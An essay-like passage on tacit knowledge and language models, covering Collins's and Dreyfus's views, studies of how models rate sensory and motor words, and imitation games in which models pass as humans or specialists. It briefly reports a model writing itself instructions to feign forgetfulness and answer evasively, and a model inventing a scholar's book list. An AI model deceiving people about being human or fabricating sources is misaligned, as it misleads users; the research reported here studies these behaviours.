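Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to argue that the rider's difficulty happens to depend on human bodies and the place where they ride. The Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so a bicycle there would fall more slowly and give the rider longer to think. The rider would gain little time, since on the same rough model the tilt would still double about every half-second. But if gravity were weak enough, the tilt would take many seconds to double, and a rider with a calculator could work out each correction using the same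 formula as on Earth.

The same reasoning applies to slower skills on Earth. Someone tying an unfamiliar knot can stop halfway, read the next step and compare the rope with a drawing, because the rope stays where it is. A juggler also works with the hands but has no time to consult instructions mid-throw. So we cannot judge how much a text can contribute to a task just by knowing that the task is manual.

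The formula also does not establish how riders keep their balance. At the right speed, a riderless bicycle can stay up because its front wheel turns toward the side it is falling to. The formula describes the path the bicycle has to follow, and it would be equally true whether a rider's nervous system used some version of it or relied on a few simple reactions.

### Typists, robots and the dispute over whose knowledge it is

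A skilled typist slows down when she goes back to the rules she learned with. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, took cases like this as evidence that expert skill does not consist of rules. In his account, experts respond directly to the situation instead of following rules as beginners do. An engineer who asks experts for their rules will therefore collect the rules for beginners, and a program built from those rules will perform like a beginner.

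Collins draws a different conclusion from the same fact. In a passage that Thornton quotes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he concedes that we can learn something about people from the slowing down, but adds that "it does not bear on the way knowledge works". A typing machine follows explicit rules without slowing down. Collins takes the same view of teaching physical skills. He calls an action mimeomorphic if a person can reproduce it by repeating the same movements, as with a salute. Teaching even these actions is complicated and involves personal contact, but Collins thinks we learn nothing about the knowledge itself from this.

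Neural networks make the dispute less clear-cut than it was when programmers wrote all the rules. If engineers train a network to balance a bicycle by trial and error, nobody has to write down a rule, and the engineers may be unable to find one in the finished network. This supports Dreyfus's view that a skill need not consist of rules that someone could state, and Collins's view that balancing doesn't require a human body. But it weakens Collins's claim that people make a process explicit when they build a machine to do it, because the trained network would help a beginner even less than Polanyi's formula.

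Thornton's objection that Collins confuses knowledge of a task with the task itself applies well to this robot. Thornton contrasts three ways in which a page might get typed. A skilled typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are. A beginner who looks for each key has explicit knowledge. A robot has no knowledge and merely carries out a process. If we look only at the process of typing, we miss these differences.

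Collins also says that a sieve sorts stones better than a person does, and that people are like complicated sieves, trees and cats, except in choosing what to do and how to do it. He agrees that a sieve knows nothing. Thornton asks how human knowledge can then be continuous with what the sieve does.

Collins came closest to an answer in his reply to Henry and Lowney, which he wrote before Thornton's paper appeared. He says that anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it. In his opinion, philosophers find tacit knowledge puzzling only because they start from a definition of knowledge that suits facts and statements. His reply is a good answer to anyone who doubts that a bodily skill counts as knowledge, but it doesn't resolve the case of the robot. The robot can also ride, yet Collins says it knows nothing because it does not share in human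 social life.

Collins wants to study knowledge as "stuff", apart from human experience, but he also holds that only humans know anything. He admitted that this position was "not quite squared-away". He said he felt instinctively that it was right but had not yet found the right way to say it.

For a developer deciding what text to filter, Thornton's distinction is more useful than Collins's argument, because the developer is concerned with what particular people could learn. The examples of a robot cyclist and a cyclist on the moon are not evidence about that.

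### How well models describe sensation and movement

A model that cannot ride a bicycle may still be able to describe how riding feels. Psychologists have measured whether models connect words with the senses and parts of the body the way people do, which is a narrower question.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings by people and models for about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how far they experienced what each word refers to through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through actions of five parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were pretrained on text alone, while GPT-4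 and Gemini had also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times, following nearly the same instructions as the people. When asked about bodily experience, the models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues instead asked them how far human beings have such experiences.

People do not agree perfectly about these ratings, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as the benchmark for each of the four models on each quality. They found no evidence that the model fell short of this benchmark in 16 of 28 comparisons on qualities that did not concern the senses or movement. The same was true in 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, all six of them with GPT-4. When they averaged the ratings, GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm, where 1 would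 mean that it put the words in the same order as people did.

Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write about movement less often, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings aren't enough to tell which is right, but the answer matters for a filter. If the first is right, the gap depends on what people happen to have written so far, much like relational tacit knowledge, and later text could close it. If the second is right, more text would make little difference.

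To see what training on images changed, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. The newer models improved most on the qualities that people associate with sight, as would be expected if images helped. The strength of that association accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26 per cent in Gemini's. Touch is among these qualities, so images may have taught the models something about how things feel. But the companies had not published enough about their training to rule out other causes. GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to the benchmark on taste, which has almost no association with sight in the human ratings, so something other than images probably helped there.

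Those models date from 2023. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models on a similar task, rating 751 English nouns on 14 qualities. On the five questions about the senses, many of the stronger models had an average correlation with people above 0.8. On the single question about movement, which asked how closely the word was related to self-motion, correlations ranged from about −0.06 to 0.69. Larger models were much better on the senses but not reliably better on movement. The average for the senses rose from −0.16 in the Llama model with 8 billion weights to 0.73 in the one with 70 billion, while the figure for movement fell from 0.53 to 0.50. One question is limited evidence for a conclusion about movement, but the weakness has appeared in two sets of models about three years apart, with different words and different human raters.

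In another experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to list the properties that came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people do. The best model's answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with people's, although two groups of people would agree almost perfectly. So the models could often judge an aspect of experience when a question named it, but did not bring it up as people would. Abstract nouns differ greatly from manual skills, but if models treat skills in the same way, a learner might have to ask what a movement should feel like before a model mentioned it.

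Further training can greatly improve the ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's ratings of English words. They measured how closely the model and people agreed on which words are alike in the senses and actions they involve. Agreement on 1,572 words rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35.

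People had therefore passed on something about bodily experience as numbers, which are strings like any others. It is less certain how much the model learned. Its ratings improved far less when Wu and colleagues trained it on sensory material written as questions and answers, so the first version may have learned mostly how to fill in rating forms. Before the extra training, the model did worst on sight, with a correlation slightly below zero. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, so training on pictures evidently does not guarantee human-like answers about seeing.

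All of these results concern what people associate with a word, which is only a small part of describing a skill. For example, the extra training taught Wu and colleagues' model to associate "shouter" with hearing and the mouth, as people do. A singing teacher would want to know how to be loud without straining the throat, which no rating covers. A model could do badly on the ratings and still give good advice learned from singing manuals, or do well on them and have no useful advice. The ratings are better evidence that text contains little about movement in general than that a model lacks any particular instruction. Whether a model that talks well about a practice also understands it is a separate question, which belongs with Collins's work on interactional expertise.

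### Whether words help someone learn a movement

Experiments on motor learning suggest that the effect of words on a bodily skill depends on what they direct the learner to do. The typist's experience therefore doesn't show that words are useless or harmful for bodily skills in general.

In 1998 the psychologist Gabriele Wulf and two colleagues had people practise on a ski simulator, a platform on wheels that slides from side to side on curved rails. They told some learners to focus on pushing with the outer foot, and others to focus on pushing on the outer wheels, which were directly under the feet. The movement was the same for both groups. The learners who focused on the wheels did better, while those who focused on their feet did no better than people given neither instruction. An accurate description of what the body does may therefore not help a learner, but a few words about where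 to direct attention can make practice more effective.

In a 2007 study, Porte and colleagues made a similar comparison while teaching medical students to suture and tie knots. Some students received a computer's precise measurements of how efficiently they moved their hands, but no advice on what to change. Others received spoken comments from an expert. The comments led to a lasting improvement that the measurements did not match.

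All the learners in both studies practised, so neither study shows that words can replace practice. The surgical expert could also watch the students and choose a comment to suit each one. A book cannot do this, and a text-trained model can respond only to what learners report, which will often leave out mistakes they haven't noticed. A model that can process video might do better. Written advice can still address common mistakes, because many beginners make the same few and an experienced teacher can write those down in advance.

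Some parts of a bodily skill are therefore easier to write down than others. The trained response cannot be conveyed in writing at all. Nobody has learned to balance by reading, and there is no reason to expect a better description to change this, because the learner's nervous system has to adjust through repeated attempts to that person's own weight, reach and reaction time. Fine perceptual judgement is nearly as hard to convey. A student can read that she should pull a stitch until the edges of the wound just meet, but she has to learn for herself how much tension that takes in different tissue.

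Cues, checks and corrections are easier to write down than the response itself. A cue directs the learner's attention, as when a cycling teacher tells a child to look ahead instead of at the front wheel. A check shows whether an attempt worked. The Glasgow physicist, for example, could explain that he looked for a ring of grease on the sapphire crystal. A correction is a change to make after a failure. A wobbling beginner may need to go faster, although most frightened beginners slow down. Someone has to notice these things before they can be written down, and experts are often poor at noticing them. But a model trained on thousands of coaching manuals, beginners' questions and accounts of failure is well placed to collect them.

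The trained response and the feel that goes with it are thus the main things that text must leave out. Text can include advice that shortens practice, and for common skills it usually does. How much the advice shortens practice probably varies a good deal. A learner with a list of checks may need only a few attempts at a slow task where each failure is visible, but she may need months for a fast task, or one where failures look alike, with or without the list. The ratings experiments cannot measure this effect. Measuring it requires a test of uplift with real learners, such as one laboratory trial with novices.

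A developer who wants to withhold such advice could still keep writing that describes a skill without helping anyone practise it, such as a physicist's analysis of cycling or a historian's remark that a craft took years to learn. Such writing is common, and a model loses something if it is removed. But a filter that searches for terms cannot easily distinguish it from a coaching manual, because both use the same vocabulary.

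## Interactional expertise, or whether talk carries practical understanding

The manager of a telescope project may never have polished a mirror, yet she can discuss polishing with the people who do it, follow their disagreements and notice when one of them dodges a question. Collins calls this ability interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a specialist practice. A person can have it without being able to do the work. The polishers have contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. They also have interactional expertise, because they talk to one another about polishing.

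A language model is in some ways like this manager. If people can gain a practical understanding of a craft from talk alone, a model trained on what practitioners have written might gain one too, or at least give equally good advice.

### How someone can learn a practice from its language

Collins developed the idea with Robert Evans, a fellow sociologist at Cardiff University. Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I* that a group develops its language and its practices together. Nobody would have invented the vocabulary of tennis without playing tennis. But one person can learn that vocabulary, and how players use it, by talking with them for long enough. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins puts it more briefly, writing that in some senses "language contains practice".

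Collins and Evans use "understanding" here to mean only what a person can show in conversation. They agree that nobody learns to serve by talking about serving, but they claim that someone who has spent long enough among players can make technical judgements as well as the players can.

The strongest form of the claim is that no test using language alone could tell the best interactional experts from people who do the work. Collins and Evans offer this as a bold conjecture, meant to provoke attempts to refute it. They did not really believe it when they began testing blind people in 2007, and were surprised to find no point at which it failed. They have since said it needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

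The conjecture is hard to test because we have to know that anyone who fails had every chance to learn the language, and that anyone who passes learned from language only. Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people with more exposure to practical work tended to understand it better. Collins replied that these people had probably also heard more of the talk. He may well be right, but one could explain away almost any failure in the same way.

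Collins's own example of interactional expertise is an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves with lasers. A passing wave changes the length L of a detector's arm by a tiny amount ΔL, and physicists express its strength as

h = ΔL / L.

A longer arm can therefore detect a weaker wave if the noise in ΔL stays the same. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down far enough, so a 4-kilometre detector would gain the remaining factor of a hundred from its length. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector, which the large one would need. It had not, and Collins asked whether the new arrangement might produce noise that the prototype had never shown. Barish agreed that it might, but said such noise was a technical nuisance, not a fundamental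 problem.

Collins got the general criticism from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he had to think of the right question during a conversation. When he annotated the transcript, he stopped just before this question and challenged readers to work out what he should say next. Readers who could not had less interactional expertise than he had, even if his explanation had made the physics seem clear to them. A similar challenge would be a good test for a language model, but it would have to use an unpublished argument because Collins put this transcript online.

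### Imitation games with human players

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with imitation games. A judge from some group sends typed questions to two hidden people, one a member of the group and one pretending to be, and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing based his 1950 test for machines on a parlour game of this kind, in which a man pretended to be a woman.

In 2006 Collins, Evans and two colleagues published the results of games with colour-blind people and with people who lack perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it. Colour-blind people have heard others talk about colour all their lives, so Collins and Evans expected them to pass as people with normal colour vision. Few people spend much time with anyone who has perfect pitch, so they expected those without it to fail. As predicted, judges could not reliably pick out the colour-blind players but usually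 caught the people pretending to have perfect pitch. The second result rules out the explanation that anyone can fake anything in a typed conversation.

Collins also played the game himself. He had followed gravitational-wave physics since 1972, most intensively from the mid-1990s. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes how he answered seven questions set by an expert in the field. Nine physicists then compared his answers with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not decide who was the physicist, and two chose Collins.

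*An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes a more elaborate version that Collins tried ten years later. A Cardiff physicist set eight technical questions, which Collins answered alongside gravitational-wave physicists, other physicists and other sociologists. He scored close to the gravitational-wave physicists and much higher than the other groups. He also marked the answers, and his marking resembled that of the gravitational-wave physicists more than anyone else's, so he could recognise a good answer as well as give one. His expertise had declined slightly since the first game.

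The rules of the first game favoured Collins in some ways. He and Evans acknowledge that it excluded mathematical questions, and personal ones such as who had supervised his doctorate. The answers were also edited to remove signs of style. These rules make sense for a test of whether he understood the substance of the physics, but much of that substance is mathematical. The game is good evidence that he could discuss detectors as physicists do, but it didn't test whether he could do the calculations their work also requires.

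### Madeleine and the dispute over bodies

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Collins agrees, but he thinks this is because the lion would have learned its language from other lions. Lions do not sit on chairs, so a language they developed among themselves would lack our concept of a chair. A lion cub that could learn to talk and grew up among people would talk about chairs as we do, even though its legs bend the wrong way for sitting on them. Collins thinks a society's language depends on the bodies most of its members have, but an individual with a very different body can still learn it.

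Madeleine is Collins's hardest human case. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described her in 1985 as a blind woman of sixty with cerebral palsy, who had never used her hands. She spoke fluently and knew a wide range of books, all of which she had heard from recordings or from people reading to her. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, used her case against Hubert Dreyfus, who held that computers cannot be intelligent because they have no bodies. Collins agreed with Lenat about bodies but maintained that computers fail because they cannot join a society.

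Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Madeleine did have a body. She had a front and a back, for instance, and could sense the difference. In their view, having a body made her language possible, so her case does not show that something without a body could learn to speak as we do. Collins replied that the interesting fact was how fluent she became with so little use of her body.

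Both sides can accept everything Sacks reported, so the case can't decide between them. Sacks was interested in a different question, how Madeleine came to use her hands for the first time, and Collins and Evans concede that his account is not a reliable source for their purposes. Sacks did not have a judge question her about cooking or carpentry alongside someone who cooked or built furniture.

A fluent speaker with no body would be a better test, and a text-trained model is closer to this than any person could be. If such a model can talk about an activity just as practitioners do, talking that way doesn't require a body. Selinger and Dreyfus could answer that the model only reproduces patterns in what people with bodies have written. But Madeleine also learned her words from people who could use their hands, so Selinger and Dreyfus would have to say that she understood the words and the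 model does not. An imitation game can't test that claim, because the judge sees only what the players say.

### Whether a text-trained model qualifies

Collins's own premises provide a good argument that talk carries practical understanding. If a practice shapes the language of its practitioners, and someone can learn to understand the practice from that language, a language model should have an excellent opportunity to do the same. It learns from more words written by practitioners than anyone could hear in a lifetime, including forum arguments that read much like speech. Collins accepts that neural networks come much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did.

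Collins argues that the immersion has to be social and that speech is the crucial part of it. Otherwise, he says, people with severe physical disabilities would not be fluent. Their fluency suggests that someone can learn a language from speech with very little practical activity, but it does not show that writing could never be enough, since they had no reason to try learning from writing alone. Madeleine's case is mixed because she grew up among people who talked to her but learned much of what she knew from books.

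Collins twice passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, but he says he "wouldn't have a hope" of passing as an expert on current AI, which he knows mostly from the press and technical blogs. This suggests that for him, reading was a poor substitute for spending time with experts. But he had read only a small part of what exists, and any advantage a model has comes from the quantity of text it is trained on.

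Collins and Evans suggest a more demanding test. An interactional expert should know, without being told, which publications the specialists take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed early detections of gravitational waves, published a paper linking them with bursts of gamma rays. It looked like any other paper in the field, but the gravitational-wave community ignored it. An outsider who found the paper in a library could not have known this. A model may now know that the paper was ignored, because Collins has written about it several times. With a new paper, the model would have to interpret a lack of discussion, and specialists don't discuss good papers either, at least until they have read them. Collins and Thorne allow that patterns in written text might lead a model to similar judgements, but they doubt that physicists would accept these in place of their own.

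Collins and Thorne also make a concession that weakens the case against models. They can imagine placing a model that handles speech in a group of gravitational-wave physicists, where it might pick up their understanding as Collins did. They think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialist one. But they say Collins lacked this too, and he passed. If so, the apprenticeship can't be necessary for interactional expertise as he measures it. The obstacle for current models would then be their lack of access to the group, which could change without any advance in how they learn.

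Some of the disagreement is about how high to set the standard. When Collins and Evans first defined the term in 2002, they asked only for "enough expertise to interact interestingly with participants" and to analyse the field as a sociologist. The critics Plaisance and Kennedy want to return to something like that standard, which many current models would probably meet. Collins and Evans now consider it much too weak. Another critic, Goddiksen, would allow that people can acquire interactional expertise in a classroom. Collins and Evans answer that a classroom gives people expertise in science as teachers present it, which differs from science at the research frontier. A model trained mainly on textbooks would be in the same position as a classroom student.

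They also propose asking how long a person has spent in conversation with the specialists. This makes sense for people, because few can take an imitation game and many overestimate what they know. But a text-trained model has spent no time in such conversations, so it would fail because of how it learned, without anyone examining what it can say.

### Language models in the imitation game

Models now do well in general versions of the game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges held typed conversations with a person and a program and then said which was the person. In this design, a program that judges cannot tell from a human should win half the time. According to *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on models that imitate particular people, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, which was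 not significantly different from chance. Of the two programs included for comparison, GPT-4o won 21 per cent and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23 per cent.

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and the results depend heavily on such instructions. They also depend on the judges and the time available. *Who are you?* describes a much larger experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a model. Players talking to a model recognised it in 60 per cent of games. In another test, with no time limit, all but one participant identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older model.

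More time does not always expose a model, however. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran games in Finnish that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected GPT-5.2 to fail. Training data contains much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In earlier games, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland had struggled to pass as majority Finns.

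Each judge questioned a person and the model together and made a final choice. Segersven and Henttonen measured the results with the identification ratio that Collins and Evans use:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided).

A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and 0 means the judges did no better than guessing. In 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives a ratio of 0.03. The model passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. But with only 36 games, the result is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36, so Finnish judges may still have a modest ability to spot the model.

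The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. They mentioned colloquial language in 23 exchanges and took it as a sign of a human every time. They were right twice and wrong 15 times. In games between people, an outsider's language usually gives them away, so the judges were using a method that works well on humans. They did slightly better when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings. They did no better than chance when they looked for signs of a body and a physical situation, though they looked for these in only 14 exchanges.

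These games test whether a model can pass as an ordinary member of the public, whereas interactional expertise concerns a specialist group. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, came closer to testing this expertise. They had rock climbers ask ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber any questions they thought would expose the machine. ChatGPT-4 passed in several areas, including slang and facts about climbing, but it did not talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear or the discipline of training.

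This seems to support Selinger and Dreyfus, but it was a pilot study of a 2023 model, and a newer one might do better. The model might also have failed because climbers write less about fear than about routes and equipment. It would help to separate these explanations if the game also included climbers' partners or parents who have never climbed but have listened to years of talk about it. If they passed where the model failed, its lack of climbing experience could not be the whole explanation. It might have needed conversation with climbers, as Collins thinks, or the general experience of having a body, as Selinger and Dreyfus think.

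A conversation of a few minutes can show that a model has learned how a group talks, and it can expose gaps that members notice immediately. It is poor evidence of practical understanding, because the judges may never ask anything that requires it. The model's instructions can also keep it from showing knowledge. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions for playing a human, which included forgetting details, answering evasively at times and avoiding seeming too helpful, whereas a good adviser should do the opposite. Collins's game is a better guide to whether a model understands a craft, because experts set difficult questions and judge the substance of the answers. The questions would have to be new, and the judges would have to let the model be as knowledgeable as it can.

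None of these programs relies only on training from text, either, so their success does not show how much of this fluency came from text.

### Advisers who cannot do the work

Collins and Evans count sports coaches who have never played their sport as interactional experts. A language model that lacks contributory expertise may help a learner in the same way, since the learner can do the physical part.

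In Collins's laser study, intermediaries who had never built a working laser failed to pass on the skill. This seems to count against the idea that talk carries practical understanding, but the laser was new and the intermediaries had not spent years among its builders. An adviser who cannot do the physical work should be more useful in an established craft, where practitioners have often discussed the common failures.

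Interactional expertise is also a limited source of new ideas. Collins once tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in a heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans later called the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. This matters less to most learners than to researchers, because learners usually want to do something that others have already done.

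The greater danger for a learner is fluent advice that is wrong. In the early days of ChatGPT, Collins asked it who he was, and it gave a plausible list of six books. One had the wrong date and a mistake in its title, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books. A reviewer of his paper did not get the same errors from a later version. Collins could spot the mistakes because he knew what he had written, but a beginner who follows a model's advice and fails may not know whether the advice was wrong or she carried it out badly.

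## Collective tacit knowledge, which is learned by living in a group

Collective tacit knowledge is the kind people acquire by living in a group. A learner without it can follow good advice exactly and still do the wrong thing, because other people decide what counts as right. A firm handshake, for example, may please one host and offend another who expected a bow. Someone with collective tacit knowledge knows which greeting each host expects.

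Collins thinks collective tacit knowledge will be much harder for machines to acquire than bodily skill. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, quotes him as writing in 2010 that nobody knows how to build a machine that could possess such knowledge "or even mimic it". Collins's reasons may rule out one of these without ruling out the other.

### Salutes, greetings and deliberate mistakes

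Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch contrast mimeomorphic actions, such as a salute, with polimorphic ones, which must take different physical forms in different social situations. A greeting, for example, may be a nod, a hug or a mock insult between old friends. Collins and Thorne note that someone who repeats the same movements in a different situation may come across as joking, hostile, mad or foreign.

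Many activities include both types of action. The movement of a salute is mimeomorphic, and a recruit can learn it by drill. But when to salute depends on the situation, and he has to know that saluting his sister at breakfast would be taken as a joke.

Another of Collins's examples is the spelling checker, which can find a misspelt word but, he argues, cannot detect when the writer misspelt it on purpose, as a novelist might to suggest an accent. A programmer could add a few lines of code to allow for a particular case. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, agrees with Collins that this repair still depends on social knowledge, because the programmer used that knowledge to decide what the code should allow.

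This is a good argument against writing out social rules one by one, but it is weaker against a system that learns from examples. A model trained on thousands of novels has seen many deliberate misspellings in context, along with reviews and classroom notes that discuss them. It may recognise a new one without being given a rule.

### Riding in traffic and judging a loaf

Balancing on a bicycle works the same way everywhere on Earth, but the conventions for riding in traffic vary by country. In some countries drivers flash their headlights to invite others to go first, and elsewhere they do it to warn others to stay back. According to a passage in a 2010 post about Collins's book on the blog Knowledge Problem, nobody can describe such conventions in moment-to-moment detail, and they are "unknowable to any entity but humans".

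Even if nobody can fully describe a social convention, machines might still be able to learn it. Children learn how close to stand to a stranger although no adult can give them the full rules. Collins needs a further reason why only humans could learn such conventions.

Collins's study of bread-making illustrates this idea. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi had claimed that the designers of a home breadmaker put a master baker's tacit knowledge into the machine and its manual. *The bread-making machine* (2007), which Collins wrote with Rodrigo Ribeiro, tests this claim. The two made bread with and without a breadmaker and compared the actions involved. The machine reproduced only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and it worked because other people supplied what was missing. Collins calls such a machine a social prosthesis, meaning that it can take a person's place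 only once people have rearranged the surroundings to suit it.

Someone also has to judge whether the loaf is acceptable. Customers at one bakery may like a dark, blistered crust that customers at another would send back as burnt. A manufacturer can build a machine that kneads well and stops baking at a set shade of brown, but has to learn the right shade from people who eat bread. If their tastes change, the machine will keep making the same loaf until someone resets it.

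A machine that learned from customers' reviews might not need anyone to reset it. It would still depend on people, since without them there would be no standard to learn. But a baker who moves to a new town depends on customers in the same way, and we do not usually conclude that the baker cannot learn what they like.

Taber similarly objects that if people can detect the cues that make an action appropriate, someone could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins answers that collective knowledge is located in society, and that individuals only share in it. He compares all the brains in a society, linked by speech, to one large neural network, and describes each person as a parasite on the network's knowledge.

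Taber finds this unconvincing because a parasite lives on something separate from itself, while a society consists of the people said to feed on it. He also points out that brain cells pass signals to one another directly, while people have to interpret what others say and often get it wrong. These are reasonable objections to the metaphor, but where the knowledge is located may not matter much for machines, since they have learned grammar, which Collins also places in society.

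### Groups within groups, and where a model comes in

Collins has since explained more fully why he doubts that machines can learn as people do. His fractal model describes society as groups within groups. A fractal is a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, as in a cauliflower, whose florets consist of smaller florets. Gravitational-wave physicists, for example, are a group within physics, which is a group within science. At every level, newcomers join by spending time with members until they share the group's unspoken understandings. Unlike a floret, a person can belong to many groups at the same level.

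Not every collection of people is a group in this sense. People with brown hair have no tacit knowledge in common, so anyone could pass as one of them in a typed conversation by lying about their hair color. Passing as a chemist is much harder if the person asking the questions is a chemist.

The top of the model contains the knowledge that nearly everyone in a society shares, such as how to speak the language, what is morally acceptable and what counts as clean or dirty. Collins divides how people acquire their knowledge into three stages, but admits the division is somewhat arbitrary.

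| Stage of socialisation | Where it happens | What people acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Family home and local community | Spoken language and moral concepts |
| Secondary | School | Written language and early technical concepts |
| Tertiary | Higher education or apprenticeship | Specialist language and skills |

According to Collins, a language model begins most of the way through the secondary stage because it learns from what people have written on the internet. It has no family and never goes through the years of talking that children do before they learn to read.

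Collins speculates that children learn what truth is in early childhood. A parent who points to a rattle always calls it a rattle. If the parent called it a dog one day and a dummy the next, the child would never learn to name things and might never learn that there is a stable world to describe. He thinks research science works similarly, because small groups of scientists who trust one another agree on what they are looking at and are careful about admitting strangers. The internet has no such boundaries, so a model trained on it takes in every opinion and has only statistics to separate the sound ones from the rest.

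He imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and who gets the whole internet instead of a family, to show that consciousness is not the issue. He argues that this child would be as conscious as any other but would not form a stable picture of the world either.

The thought experiment probably exaggerates how unstable writing is. People disagree online about politics and medicine, but hardly ever about whether a rattle is a dog. Most ordinary words keep the same meaning across millions of documents, which gives a model much of the consistency that Collins thinks a parent provides.

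Collins and Thorne's own results also suggest that a model can read everything and still tell accepted claims from rejected ones. In 2025 they asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, a claim with many active supporters online. All 18 models answered no, and many explained that the study behind the claim was fraudulent or that its publisher had retracted it.

Collins and Thorne do not know whether the models got this answer from the balance of the written record or from developers' corrections. Collins calls such corrections retrospective socialisation, because the developers act as parents after the fact. He cites a report in *TIME* that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of pieces of text to a firm in Kenya, where workers labelled the toxic ones to train a program. Judgements about what is toxic appear to be common to Kenya and Western countries, so he thinks people probably acquire them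 fairly early in life.

He regards these corrections as an unreliable substitute for an upbringing, and he may be right. But he concedes that people also learn by being corrected, and the labels did give the model human judgements to learn from. The three stages describe how a model's history differs from a person's, but finding out which judgements the model will get wrong requires testing it.

A model may miss recent changes in a group's standards, because it learns nothing new from its training text after training stops. The version of ChatGPT that Collins first wrote about had no information from after 2021. Many models can now search the web, which helps with news. It probably helps less with a change in manners that people have noticed but not yet written about.

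### Why physicists ignored a fringe paper

In a 2014 study, Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper and asked whether they planned to follow it up. The paper, by a university physics professor, attacked the standard method of detecting gravitational waves, which uses laser beams in long tubes with the air pumped out. One respondent found the text good and the figures clear, and added, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but none of the respondents intended to study it further.

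Collins asked why, and combined the answers with his own knowledge of the field into a list of eight grounds for ignoring the paper:

- Their training directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something about the style was wrong, in ways that are hard to spell out.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this paper or a similar one by him.
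- He had little record of scientific achievement.
- The same few people kept appearing as authors in the journal and citing one another.
- It was a typical crank paper against relativity, and the time for taking such papers seriously had passed.

Collins himself added the point about training, and the physicists supplied the others. Collins and Thorne accept that someone could turn the point about citations into a formula by counting how often authors cite themselves and their associates. But they say it would be hard to know where to set the limit, and they joke that their own paper might fail because it cites Collins many times. They class the remaining judgements as tacit. Physicists learn these during their training, mostly by talking to other physicists in small groups.

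Calling all of these facts tacit seems too broad. A librarian could look up the author's publications and how often anyone cites the journal, but not how much these facts matter. It is evidence about a journal if a physicist with thirty years in the field has never heard of it, but not if a first-year student hasn't. The physicists' tacit knowledge is mainly knowing how to weigh such facts together.

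Collins and Thorne argue that language models cannot learn to do this as physicists do, because they do not take part in physicists' conversations. Even if a model reached similar judgements from the statistics of written physics, Collins and Thorne think physicists would be uncomfortable relying on it, since a system that discounts whatever is rare would reject every new idea. Physicists also have to recognise ideas just outside what is currently acceptable. For example, when Joseph Weber claimed that his type of detector was far more sensitive than anyone had believed, they gave the claim some attention because he had earned their respect.

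This objection applies to the physicists as well. They rejected the paper partly because they had never heard of its author, which would also be true of most newcomers with a good idea. One of them acknowledged "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". The physicists presumably manage this risk better than someone relying on a simple citation count would, but we can't tell from the survey how much better, because Collins chose a paper he expected them to reject and included no sound paper by an equally obscure author for comparison.

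Collins and Thorne also do not report asking a model about the paper. A fair test would use new papers, some from the fringe and some by unknown authors with something worthwhile to say. Physicists would choose which to follow up, and models would try to predict their choices, first from the text alone and then from the text and the authors' publication records. The difference in accuracy would indicate how much of the physicists' judgement depends on facts that anyone can look up.

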